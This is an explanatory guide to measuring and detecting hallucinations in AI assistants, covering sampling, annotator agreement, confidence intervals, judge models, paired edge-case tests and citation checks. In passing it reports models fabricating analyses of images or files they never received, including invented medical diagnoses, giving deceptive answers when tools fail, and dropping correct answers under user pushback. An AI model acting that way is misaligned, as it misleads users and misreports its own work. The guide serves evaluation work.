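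o3 has a very slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o per claim but a slightly higher one per response. It wrote more claims per response, which gave it more chances to make a major error.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that claim-level rates also depend on how the evaluator splits the text. If only the year is wrong in "Dana joined in 2019 as finance director", the sentence's error rate is 100% when it is counted as one claim and 50% when it is counted as two. For most products, the share of answers with a moderate or severe error is a better main figure to report, because people usually read and act on whole answers. Claim-level labels are more useful to engineers looking for the cause of an error.

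### Drawing the sample

The team next sorts its logged answers into domains and draws a random sample of perhaps 300 from each. It should take no more than one answer from any conversation. Because early mistakes can carry over into later turns, ten answers from one conversation contain less information than ten from different ones.

User complaints can't replace a random sample for measuring an error rate. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and warned that the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in production. Such conversations are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they should be kept separate from the random sample, along with any deliberately difficult test inputs.

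### Labelling and agreement

Two people who know the subject should label each answer without seeing each other's work. The team then measures how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

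Suppose two labellers each flag 15 of 300 answers, but both flag only 5 of the same answers. They agree on 280 answers, or 93%. If each had flagged 5% of answers at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only 0.30.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found this pattern in chatbot answers to medical questions. The first labellers, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, agreed on 85% of their paired judgements, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was about 0.15. The researchers then asked medical experts to rule on 834 suspicious sections of text. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first labeller and an expert, the labeller had passed a section in which the expert found an error. This suggests that a single reading misses many errors, though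 70% isn't the miss rate for ordinary text, because the researchers chose suspicious sections.

Annotators usually agree more when they have a trustworthy answer to compare against. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* worked from verified answers and evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to search documents of up to 94,000 characters, and their kappa was 0.46. The tasks differed in other ways too, but supplying the relevant passage or a verified answer is easy to try when agreement is poor.

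If two full sets of labels are too expensive, the second person can label a random sample of the answers. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), one annotator labelled 900 answers and another labelled 300 of them, which gave a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). This checks whether the rules are clear, but nobody checks the other 600 answers for what the first annotator missed.

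Two full sets of labels also allow a rough estimate of the errors that both people missed. Suppose an expert confirms that all 25 answers flagged by either labeller in the kappa example are errors. The second labeller found 5 of the first one's 15 errors, or a third. If the second labeller found a third of all errors, the 15 they flagged imply a total of 45, including 20 that neither found. The true total is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for the other.

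### Settling disputes

Chen and colleagues began with two annotators per item, added two more when those two disagreed, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Adding votes helps with careless mistakes, but for a disputed point of law or medicine, a team needs an expert who can explain the ruling and amend the written rules.

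A judge model, like the one that checks claims in HalluHard, can suggest answers for the expert to review. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 alone flagged 389 of the 834 sections, and the experts upheld most of the flags they reviewed. But GPT-5 also passed sections that the experts considered wrong, about a fifth of the 834, so it cannot replace the human labellers. The experts were fallible too. When two of them ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.05.

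The expert should not know who or what flagged an answer. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed news summaries where two models had both rejected the original human label. The reviewers sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one dataset and 87% in another. However, the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they had read the models' explanations first. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the explanations may also have swayed the reviewers.

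### Putting an interval around the rate

If 12 of 300 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 4%, but another random sample would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula, 4% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 1.8% to 6.2%. This formula works badly when the sample contains few errors, and when it contains none, the interval is 0% to 0%.

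The Wilson interval is a better choice. For a measured rate p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 12 errors in 300 answers is about 2.3% to 6.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for samples below a few hundred. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson for right-or-wrong scores after simulating samples of 15 to 100. Quadrupling the sample to 1,200 answers, with 48 errors, narrows the interval only to 3.0% to 5.3%.

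If you check 300 answers and find no errors, a true error rate of about 1% is still plausible, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. At 100,000 answers a month, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 wrong answers.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If labellers miss 30% of errors, a measured error rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 5.7%, and a larger sample will not reveal the difference.

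### Averages that hide a bad domain

Suppose the employee assistant covers three domains, and the team labels 300 answers from each. All the numbers are invented.

| Domain | Share of traffic | Wrong out of 300 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook questions | 80% | 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| Benefits questions | 15% | 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| Employment law | 5% | 60 | 20% | 15.9% to 24.9% |

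To get the overall error rate, the team multiplies each domain's rate by its share of traffic and adds the results: 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.2%. A manager who sees only the 3.2% may approve the product, even though it gets one in five employment-law answers wrong.

Equal samples from each domain make the bad domain visible. A single random sample of 300 from all traffic would contain only about 15 employment-law answers. If 3 of them were wrong, the confidence interval would run from 7% to 45%. But oversampling a rare domain distorts the overall error rate unless the team weights each domain by its share of traffic. Dividing the 78 errors by 900 answers gives 8.7%, nearly three times the true figure for this traffic, because employment law makes up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic.

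The weighted rate needs its own interval. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over the domains, where w is a domain's share of traffic. Here that is about 0.7 points, so the overall rate lies roughly between 1.9% and 4.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the handbook questions. Labeling more of those would make the total more precise, but a team more worried about lawsuits should label more employment law questions.

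### Stretching the labels with a judge model

A judge model can grade far more answers than people can, but its mistakes don't cancel out. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that uses the human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose a judge model flags errors in 6% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300 of those answers, it flags 5%, while human reviewers find errors in 8%. The judge's estimate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 is 9%. This correction works only if the sample is random and nobody has used it to improve the judge's prompt.

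The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With n human labels among N answers, the result is about as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone. If ρ² is 0.4, the 300 labels are about as precise as 490. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with humans. In some simulated comparisons, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 against human labels produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

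### What a test set for detectors needs

The labelled answers have a second use, which is to test any detector the team is considering. Chen and colleagues set out seven requirements for such a test set:

- The errors arise naturally in models' answers.
- People have verified the labels.
- The tasks involve long documents, in which errors are hard to spot.
- The labels for training detectors contain realistic mistakes, as a product team's labels would.
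- The errors include both contradictions of the source and additions to it.
- The answers come from several models.
- The questions come from several domains.

None of the 23 existing sets the researchers examined meets all seven requirements. The biggest gaps are realistic training labels, which no set supplied ready-made, and long retrieval tasks. Only five sets use retrieval, and their documents are fairly short. The researchers' own set, TRIVIA+, meets all seven because they built it to do so. A product team that only wants to test a detector on its own product can skip some requirements, such as the variety of models.

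In TRIVIA+, 35% of the 3,224 answers contain something that the supplied documents do not support. Chen and colleagues favoured questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so this is not an ordinary error rate. The rate varies by source, from 14.4% for questions on COVID documents (interval 9.5% to 21.2%, from 139 answers) to 50.0% for DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs.

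No detector achieved a high F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple grading prompt, scored 69.4%. It found 82% of the bad answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were fine. Its F1 was 62.1% on documents longer than 5,000 characters and 71.2% on those under 1,000. Errors were rarer in the long-document group, which by itself lowers F1, so length may not explain the whole difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current detectors probably do better.

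The experiment on labels will stay relevant longer. When the researchers replaced the human test labels with labels from a judge model, one judge-based detector scored 92.9%, compared with 69.2% on the human labels. If a team uses one model to write the labels and then tests a similar model against them, it is largely measuring whether the two models make the same mistakes.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

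Natural errors are rare and expensive to label, so many test sets contain synthetic ones, which researchers make by altering correct text or telling a model to hallucinate. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) defends the practice for these reasons and adds that whoever plants an error knows exactly where it is.

But planted errors can differ from ordinary answers in ways unrelated to truth, such as length. HaluEval, a widely used dataset, contains wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in the question-answering part, these average 66 characters, compared with 14 for the ordinary answers. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would catch about 95% of the planted errors and only about 10% of the ordinary answers.

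Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but the same method reached only 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors. HaluEval's shorter documents and higher share of errors raise the score but don't explain the whole gap. On the shortest TRIVIA+ documents, the detector still scored only 72.5%. Its AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are, was 99.9% on HaluEval and 77.7% on TRIVIA+.

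Other tasks show similar differences. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the fake references that researchers made by altering real ones and 66% of those that language models had invented, though the sample of real-world fakes was small. *HalOmi* (2023), a translation dataset with labels for hallucinations and omissions, warns that results from artificially disturbed translations probably do not carry over to natural ones. Some planted errors may still be hard to detect, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a product.

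A team that relies on natural errors will need time to collect enough of them, because recall depends only on the wrong answers. A sample of 300 answers with 12 errors provides just 12 tests of recall. A detector that catches 10 of the 12 has a measured recall of 83% and a Wilson interval from 55% to 95%. A worked example in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 30 errors and a recall of 88%, still has an interval from 72% to 96%. The team can use planted errors to rule out weak detectors early, while it collects enough natural errors to find out whether the others are good enough.

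## Finding the edge cases where a reliable system fails

A product can have a low overall error rate and still fail often on one narrow kind of question, such as questions about rules that changed last month. Suppose these questions make up 0.5% of traffic and the product gets 18% of them wrong. A random sample of 300 answers will include one or two answers to them on average, with a 22% chance of including none and about a 24% chance of including at least one that is wrong. Yet at 100,000 answers a month, the product would get about 90 of these questions wrong.

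The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British government services and found that the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a long tail of poor ones. If a kind of question makes up 0.5% of traffic, a team would have to label about 20,000 randomly sampled answers to get 100 examples of it, so writing 100 such questions takes much less work.

### Pairs that differ in one condition

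To find edge cases, a team starts with the facts that the product needs for a correct answer and lists the conditions under which those facts would be missing, changed or ambiguous. For each condition, it writes pairs of inputs that differ only in that condition, runs both halves and compares the error rates. These are possible pairs for an invented assistant that answers questions about British state benefits and health charges:

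| Condition | Ordinary input | Edge-case input |
|---|---|---|
| Little-documented subject | Who can claim Universal Credit? | Who can apply to one small council's hardship fund? |
| Changed fact | A question about a rule that has stayed the same for years | A similar question about a rule that changed last month |
| Rule that varies by place | I live in England. Do I pay for prescriptions? | Do I pay for prescriptions? |
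| False premise | When is the Winter Fuel Payment due? | When is the Summer Fuel Payment due? (There isn't one.) |
| No available answer | What is the rate this year? | What will the rate be in ten years? |
| File that failed to load | A question about an attached letter | The same question without the letter |
| Conflicting sources | The current guide | The current guide and an outdated one |
| Long input | A two-page letter | The same text inside a 200-page file |
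| Less common language | A question in English | The same question in Yoruba |
| Different wording | Can I claim if I work 20 hours a week? | I work 20 hours a week, so I can't claim, right? |

When the condition is a missing file, a language or a wording, the questions in both halves of the test can ask for the same information. Questions about an obscure fund and a famous benefit have to differ, so the team has to match them in other ways, such as the type of answer required. If all the questions about unchanged rules need a yes or no, and all those about changed rules need an exact amount, the test partly measures how much harder amounts are to get right.

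The team should write down the correct response to each half before running the test, because the two may differ. When the letter is missing, the only correct response is to say so.

Removing a source also shows whether the product uses it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without an image, because you can't tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a system's answers barely change without the image, they aren't based on it. The same test works for text. If an assistant gives the same refund terms with and without the refund policy, it may be answering from memory, and its answers may be wrong once the policy changes.

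### Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the British fact-checking charity published in October 2026, covers several of these conditions. For ten weeks, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. The team annotated repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple factual ones to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team used five criteria:

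- *Factuality*: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency*: the chatbot expresses uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be stale.
- *Consistency*: the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- *Civic responsibility*: answers on democratically important questions are balanced and do not amplify misinformation.

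The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, including policies and figures that had changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person in Scotland could do the wrong thing by following an answer that is correct for England.

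Attribution to sources was also uneven. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. As the study's title suggests, a chatbot can get the same question wrong one day and right the next.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate for public information, and 70 daily answers to one question still test only one fact. But repeating a question can reveal intermittent errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test has a 10% chance of catching the error, while asking on ten different days has about a 65% chance, if the errors are independent. A team should therefore run its pairs on several days and record the dates.

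### Changed facts and rules that vary by place

Tests by Which?, a British consumer organisation, found outdated answers. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

Stale knowledge is one cause of failure. For example, the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Changes before the cutoff can cause errors too, probably because years of web pages give the old figure and only a few give the new one. A good test therefore includes changes from several dates before and after the cutoff.

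Some rules depend on the user's circumstances as well as on the country. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. Which? notes that the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need. The answer would have been right for travellers on a visa, but the user hadn't said whether they needed one.

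A good assistant would ask, or give the rule for each case. Models differ in how often they do this, and a newer model isn't always better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for much less context in health conversations than GPT-5.2, which made it weaker when information might be missing. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, asks focused questions when the user's answer could change the outcome. The prescription pair tests for this behaviour directly, provided graders mark as wrong any answer that assumes a location without saying so.

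### Subjects that few people have written about

HalluHard found that models guess more often about obscure real things than about invented ones, so the edge-case half of these pairs should use real subjects. For the benefits assistant, good candidates are small local funds and rarely claimed allowances.

Breaking news is also thinly documented at first. In August 2026, Full Fact described mistakes Grok had made about videos spreading online. Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv. It also said that a Metropolitan Police video of a rally in London showed a protest from 2020. Chatbots misjudged some false claims even after fact checks had appeared, so a shortage of sources doesn't explain every case. Full Fact collected these examples because they were mistakes, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

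### False premises and questions with no answer

A question has a false premise when it takes something untrue for granted, as the question about a Summer Fuel Payment does. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%.

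Other questions have no answer, or leave out something the answer depends on. AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain on both kinds. In OpenAI's results from August 2025, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for abstention, and o3 on 44%. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to include such questions in any test.

The ordinary question in the pair is essential because an assistant that replied "that payment doesn't exist" to everything would score perfectly on false premises. Its failure would show only on the question about the real Winter Fuel Payment.

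### Files and images that never arrived

To test how models handle missing inputs, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and left the questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the original source of these figures, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs or broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

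People still quote the 86.7%, but it describes a model from early 2025. Later results are mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, gives these rates for the missing-image test:

| Model | Lenient output rules | Strict output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% | 88.8% |

These figures count any attempt to answer, while the 2025 test of GPT-5 counted responses that a grader classed as deceptive, so the rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in scoring. The two models in the table can be compared directly, and the newer one did worse. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and invented a number.

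Many products impose this kind of format so that other software can read the answer. A format that requires a number should also accept a value meaning "could not read the file", and the team should test the missing-file case with the product's real format.

Asadi and colleagues tested more kinds of images with Phantom-0, a benchmark of questions about images that were not provided, in 20 categories across medicine, science and everyday life. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark testing, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5 therefore applied to one set of questions and instructions, and would have been a poor forecast for a different product.

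Models from 2026 seem to do better, though not perfectly. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for tools the model didn't have, and the other had missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. On one set, the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's underlying model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs.

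A model asked about a missing image can invent a serious diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. Taken together, diseases came up more often than normal findings and refusals, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes these answers to training data that always pair a question with its image, so a model never learns what to do without one. On this account, the model answers as if it had seen the kind of image that its training data make likely, and people tend to publish images that show something noteworthy.

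A team may not be able to tell from an accuracy score that images have stopped reaching the model. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. The test must also remove the image without telling the model. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly, so telling the model changes the behaviour that the team wants to measure.

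*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that Claude wrote and Hetzscholdt published in October 2026, lists several ways files fail: scanned PDFs with no readable text, links behind a login page, and files that the software cuts off at a length limit. A team can recreate these failures by sending an empty file, the text of a login page, and the first tenth of a document. Broken tools need a separate test. When OpenAI made a browsing tool return errors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave deceptive answers at similar rates (9.4% and 9.1%), even though GPT-5.2 was much worse than GPT-5.1 with missing images.

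### Conflicting sources and long documents

A search can return a false or outdated page alongside a correct one, or instead of it. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI-generated audio. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a pro-Russian propaganda operation (Euronews, 2025). According to The Decoder, web search was meant to fix outdated answers but led chatbots to draw on unreliable sources. After Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites, it began citing the network's social media posts, so blocking a list of sites was not enough.

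Those results are over a year old, and none of the chatbots in Full Fact's 2026 study repeated the core misinformation it tested, although the questions were different. Product teams are more likely to face a more ordinary version of the problem, such as two editions of the same handbook in one folder. In the pair of tests for this condition, the assistant gets the current edition alone and then both editions. Swapping the order of the two documents shows whether it chooses by date or favours whichever comes first.

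An assistant can fail on a long input because the software drops part of the text, or because the model receives all of it but overlooks the relevant passage. To distinguish the two causes, the team can place the same passage near the start, middle and end of a long file. If the assistant fails only when the passage is near the end, truncation is a likely cause, and the team can confirm it by checking what text the model received.

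### Languages and wordings

OpenAI has published something close to a paired test of languages, in which professional translators put the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, into 14 languages. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 80.8% in Yoruba, 88.0% in Swahili, and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other twelve. Its error rate was 19.2% in Yoruba, more than twice the 8.7% in Spanish, its best language. A team that tested only in widely spoken languages would have missed that difference.

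A good result in a major language isn't proof of reliability either. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers about the news in 14 languages and found that assistants routinely misrepresented it in all of them. If an assistant often fails on the ordinary half of a pair, a small gap between the halves means only that it does badly on both.

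Changes in wording can affect accuracy even within one language. The ODI found that models gave shorter, less accurate answers when prompts included examples. Developers often add examples to improve a product's answers, and they can check whether this works by running the same questions with and without them.

A user's objection can also change the answer. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment in a report by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers got correct climate answers from 15 models, then repeatedly disputed those answers. Every model eventually accepted some incorrect claims, though not every answer changed. The paired test for this effect gives one conversation a neutral follow-up and the other an objection with no new evidence.

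### A worked example

Suppose the team behind the benefits assistant suspects that it fails on recently changed rules. It writes 200 pairs of questions. Each pair has one question about a rule that has stayed the same for at least two years and one about a rule that changed in the last six months, matched by type and difficulty. The numbers are invented:

| | Changed rule: right | Changed rule: wrong | Total |
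|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rule: right | 161 | 35 | 196 |
| Unchanged rule: wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The assistant gets 2% of questions about unchanged rules wrong (95% Wilson interval 0.8% to 5.0%) and 18% of those about changed rules (13.3% to 23.9%). To judge the difference, the team looks at the 38 pairs in which only one answer is wrong. If the change of rule made no difference, these would split about evenly, but they split 35 to 3. With b = 35, c = 3 and n = 200 pairs, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 16 points, and its standard error is:

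√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 to 22 points.

If 5% of the assistant's questions are about changed rules and the rest are about unchanged ones, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 18% = 2.8%. Questions about changed rules then account for almost a third of all errors. The team could keep a list of recent changes and have the assistant link to the official page instead of answering questions about them. If the software recognised every such question, the error rate among answers given would fall to 2%, but the assistant would decline 5% of questions. If it recognised only 80% of them, the error rate would be about 2.2%.

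A closer look at the errors may allow a narrower restriction. Suppose half of the 200 changed-rule questions asked for an amount of money and half asked who was eligible, and the assistant got 31 amounts and 5 eligibility questions wrong. The team might withhold only the amounts. But the interval for 5 errors in 100 is 2.2% to 11.2%, and the team noticed this split only after seeing the results. It should test the assistant on a new set of eligibility questions before letting it answer that kind of question. It could also rerun the questions about amounts with the current official page in the prompt. If the errors nearly disappear, the assistant can answer those questions when it has that page and decline when it doesn't.

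## Checking output with rules, lookups and code execution

Ordinary software can catch some errors without any model's judgement. For example, it can check whether a product code is in the catalogue or whether a column of figures adds up to the stated total. These checks are cheap, usually give the same result every time and produce a reason that a reviewer can read, so a team should run them before paying for a judge model. They apply to only some claims, so each check needs three possible results: passed, failed and could not check. A team that counts "could not check" as a pass will overestimate how much it has verified.

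| Check | Catches | Misses | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a paper, court case, product or package | Names that no registry contains | Real items that are the wrong ones | Items the registry doesn't cover, spelling variants |
| Matching quotations word for word | Invented or altered wording | Real words out of context | Line breaks, scanning errors, translations |
| Recomputing totals | Arithmetic mistakes | Wrong figures that add up | Rounding |
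| Checking dates, units and permitted values | Impossible or implausible values | Wrong values in the normal range | Rare but genuine values |
| Compiling code and running tests | Broken syntax, missing functions, failures on tested inputs | Failures on untested inputs | Missing packages, unreliable tests |
| Validating tool calls | Functions and arguments that don't exist | Valid calls that do the wrong thing | An outdated list of functions |

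### Quotations

To check a quotation, the software first removes differences that don't matter, such as curly quotation marks and words hyphenated across two lines. It then searches the source for the exact string. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software searches for each part and checks that the parts appear in the right order and close together.

Accepting near matches would reduce false alarms, but it could also let through a quotation whose meaning has changed. Removing "not" from a 20-word sentence, for example, leaves 95% of its words in place. It is safer to fail an inexact quotation and show a reviewer the closest passage.

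A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. If a handbook says that employees "need not give notice in writing", an answer that quotes only "give notice in writing" passes a check for exact wording. Some products can prevent altered wording by having the model return a passage number and the software copy the text.

### Totals, dates and units

Recomputing a total is simple except for rounding. Three costs of £10.40 add up to £31.20, but a table in whole pounds shows 10, 10, 10 and a total of 31. If n figures and their total are each rounded to the nearest whole number, the rounded figures can add up to as much as (n + 1)/2 more or less than the rounded total. For a table of 40 rows that is 20.5, which is enough to hide a real mistake. The software should therefore use the unrounded figures if it has them. It should also compare each figure with the source, because a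 model that copies 1,500 as 1,050 and then adds correctly will pass a check of the total.

Rules for dates and units catch impossible or very unlikely values. "Monday 12 June 2026" must contain a mistake because that day is a Friday. A dose of 100 mg of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that patients usually take in micrograms, is probably a unit error. But no range rule will catch an answer that gives 125 micrograms when the patient's record lists 100. Dates such as 03/04/2026 are ambiguous because they mean 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so the product should require one format.

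### Code and tool calls

Compiling code catches syntax errors and, in many languages, calls to functions that don't exist. Python usually reports a missing function only when the program runs the line that calls it, so an invented call such as `pandas.read_jsonl` can go unnoticed in a branch that no test runs.

Tests show only how code behaves on the inputs they use. A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), an early study of hallucinations in generated code, found that they often conflict with what the user asked for. If the same model writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so someone should write at least some tests from the original requirements. Hallucinated code can also contain memory leaks or security holes, according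 to the survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), and ordinary tests often miss these. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the specified property.

A test can also fail when the code is right, perhaps because a package is missing or the test depends on today's date. Running the tests on code known to work helps identify such cases. Generated code should run in an isolated environment, without passwords or access to the company's network.

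Software can check each of an agent's tool calls against the list of real functions before running it. Suppose the employee assistant can call `book_leave` with an employee number, a start date and an end date. The check would reject a call to `book_holiday`, a missing date, or an end date before the start date. It would accept a correctly formatted request with a colleague's employee number, so the software should take that number from the user's login, not from the model. The format should also let the model report missing information, so that it doesn't invent a value for a required field.

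### A citation check, step by step

A reference contains several facts that software can check separately:

1. *Parse the reference* into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper).
2. *Query a registry by identifier*, then compare the titles, because an invented reference may carry another paper's DOI.
3. *Search by title* if there is no identifier or it leads to the wrong paper. Searching several registries reduces the gaps in coverage.
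4. *Compare the authors and year* with those in the closest record.
5. *Sort the reference* into found, mismatched or not found.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a similar procedure to check references from ten models. The software searched three registries, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored each match out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

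Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A score of 80 or more counts as confirmed, 65 to 79 as probable, and anything lower as hallucinated.

The formula has a weakness with short titles. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, gives three versions of a reference to a famous 2015 paper in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. With Naser's weights, and no partial credit for a wrong year, they score as follows:

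| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, "Deep learning", 2015 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| The same, with the title misspelt "Deep leaning" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Samuel LeCun Jackson, "Deep learning", 2021 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A real reference with a typing mistake gets the same score as an invented one. Comparing the title, author and year separately solves this. The misspelt title differs by one letter and everything else agrees, so the software can mark the reference as found. The Jackson reference has a real title but the wrong author and year, so it is mismatched.

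A correct reference can still produce a mismatch when a paper has more than one version. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study of invented software packages, appeared online in 2024 and in the proceedings of the 2025 USENIX Security conference, so both years are correct. Kalai and colleagues changed the title of their paper on hallucination when *Nature* published it. The software should compare a reference with every version of the paper it can find.

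The same steps work for a court case, using the volume and page number as the identifier, and for a product, using its catalogue number. Some legal databases lack unpublished rulings, and a current catalogue may omit discontinued products.

### Why "not found" doesn't prove invention

Naser tested the procedure on 225 references by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for each one. The model judged all 75 confirmed references and 71 of the 75 probable ones to be real. It also found 8 of the 75 that the procedure had classed as hallucinated. A real reference may be classed as hallucinated because the registry doesn't cover a book, a report or a journal in another language, or because the software split the reference in the wrong place.

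Whether a reference marked "not found" is likely to be invented depends on where it came from. The models Naser tested wrote references from memory, and between 11.4% and 56.8% of those references failed the check, depending on the model. Most missing references in a list like that are probably invented, while most in a bibliography compiled by a careful person are probably real. The product can block a missing reference or send it to a reviewer, but it shouldn't state that the work doesn't exist.

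Lookups are fast enough to run on every reference: in Naser's study, the median time was 1.2 seconds for all three registries. Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. It had an AUROC of 83.4% on models that were not in its training data. The classifier might help decide which references to look up first, but it is a poor substitute for the lookup.

### Invented references in published science

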